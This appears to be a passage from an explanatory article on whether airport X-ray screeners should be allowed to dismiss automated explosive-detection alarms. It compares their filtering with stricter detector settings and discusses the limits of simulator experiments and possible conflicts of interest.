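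These results depend heavily on the assumed bomb rate and the cost of an attack. One bomb in a billion bags would mean several a year worldwide, which is probably an overestimate. If the rate were a tenth of that, clearing would be cheaper than searching in every row about real bombs. If a successful attack cost $10 billion, searching would be cheaper in all of them.

Bombs may be rare partly because attackers expect airports to find them. If screeners cleared every alarm, attacks might become more common, so a calculation based on today's attack rate undervalues searching.

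A screener with 15 seconds per image can't work any of this out, and can't know the real rate of attacks. The consequences are also different for the screener than for the public, since the screener has to deal with an impatient queue. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to follow alarms when they can't check them and misses are much more serious than false alarms. They point out that airline pilots already have to follow the alerts of their collision-avoidance system instead of judging each one.

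### Is dismissing alarms just good filtering?

A defender of on-screen resolution could say that dismissing alarms is screeners' job. They dismissed around nine in ten of the false alarms and a much smaller share of the true ones, so most dismissals avoided an unnecessary search.

But an airport can also avoid pointless searches by setting the detector to require more evidence before it raises an alarm. Letting screeners dismiss alarms is worthwhile only if they dismiss fewer true alarms than a stricter detector would fail to raise, for the same number of searches.

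With the standard detector in 2020, screeners reduced false alarms from 20% of harmless bags to about 2%. An equally sensitive detector (d′ of 1.9), set strictly enough to mark only 2% of harmless bags, would mark about 45% of explosives. The screeners upheld alarms on at least 65 of every 100 IEDs, so they caught at least 20 that the stricter detector would have missed. They upheld alarms on only about 43 of every 100 bare explosives. For those, using the stricter setting and searching every marked bag would have given about the same result.

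The results for electronics are similar. Screeners upheld alarms on about 44 of every 100 bombs in trays and 35 of every 100 in bags. A stricter detector with the same numbers of false alarms would have marked about 40 and 33. These comparisons assume that a detector's hit and false-alarm rates follow the normal curve as its setting changes. The two detectors with a d′ of 1.9 in the 2020 experiment fit that assumption, but real detectors may not.

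Screeners filter alarms well when an IED is recognisable, but with bare explosives and bombs hidden in electronics, they add little or nothing to what adjusting the detector's setting could achieve.

### From the simulator to the checkpoint

Explosives appeared in about 4% of the images in the electronics experiment, 9% in the 2020 experiment and 12% in the miscue experiment. At checkpoints the share is 1–2%, even counting tests. If screeners adjust to how often alarms are true, they should dismiss more true alarms at checkpoints than in the simulator. If 4% of alarms are true (the PPV) and d′ is 1.3, screeners who used clever matching, upholding only the most suspicious 4% of alarms, would uphold 29% of the true ones. Screeners who tried to get the most answers right would uphold only about 4% of them.

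Real dismissal rates may be lower. Screeners at work get feedback on projected threats, and those who miss too many may have to retrain, so a miss has worse consequences for them than it did for participants in the experiments. Officers who know that any bag might be a covert test may also be more careful. The calculation shows how much could depend on the PPV, but dismissals still need to be measured at an airport.

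The simulators also had no queues, passengers or search tables, so rejecting a bag had no consequences for the screener. At a checkpoint, a rejection makes work for a colleague and delays a passenger, which probably makes screeners more willing to clear bags. Manzey and colleagues found that extra work brought back the cry-wolf effect even when students could check their alarms. With one more task to do, 3 of the 12 students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

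In the electronics and miscue experiments, X-ray experts placed the simulated alarms by hand, so they chose which harmless objects set off alarms and which bombs did not. A real detector may make different mistakes, which screeners may find easier or harder to recognise. Each of these two experiments also used screeners from a single airport.

For these reasons, the exact dismissal rates may not apply at airports. The differences between targets are more likely to apply, because the targets were compared under the same conditions. A bare explosive should still be harder to recognise than a complete bomb when there is a queue or when targets are rare.

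Most of the experiments with professional screeners come from Schwaninger's group in Switzerland. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) lists him as the centre's chairman and includes interviews with two customers that train staff with its X-ray software, the Chilean customs service and Australia's agriculture department. Huegli and colleagues used images and a simulator from CASRA in the miscue experiment, and two of the four researchers list CASRA as an affiliation. The researchers report no conflict of interest.

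A training provider gains if airports believe screeners' skill matters. But the group's main recommendation, to search every alarmed bag, gives screeners less say over alarms, so commercial interest isn't an obvious explanation for it. The bigger worry is that experiments with similar images, software and methods may share flaws. Researchers in Berlin and Tel Aviv have independently shown that people ignore useful alarms, but they tested students on simpler tasks. An independent group could check the findings better by repeating the comparison of bare explosives and IEDs, using its own images, alarms from a real detector and screeners from several countries.
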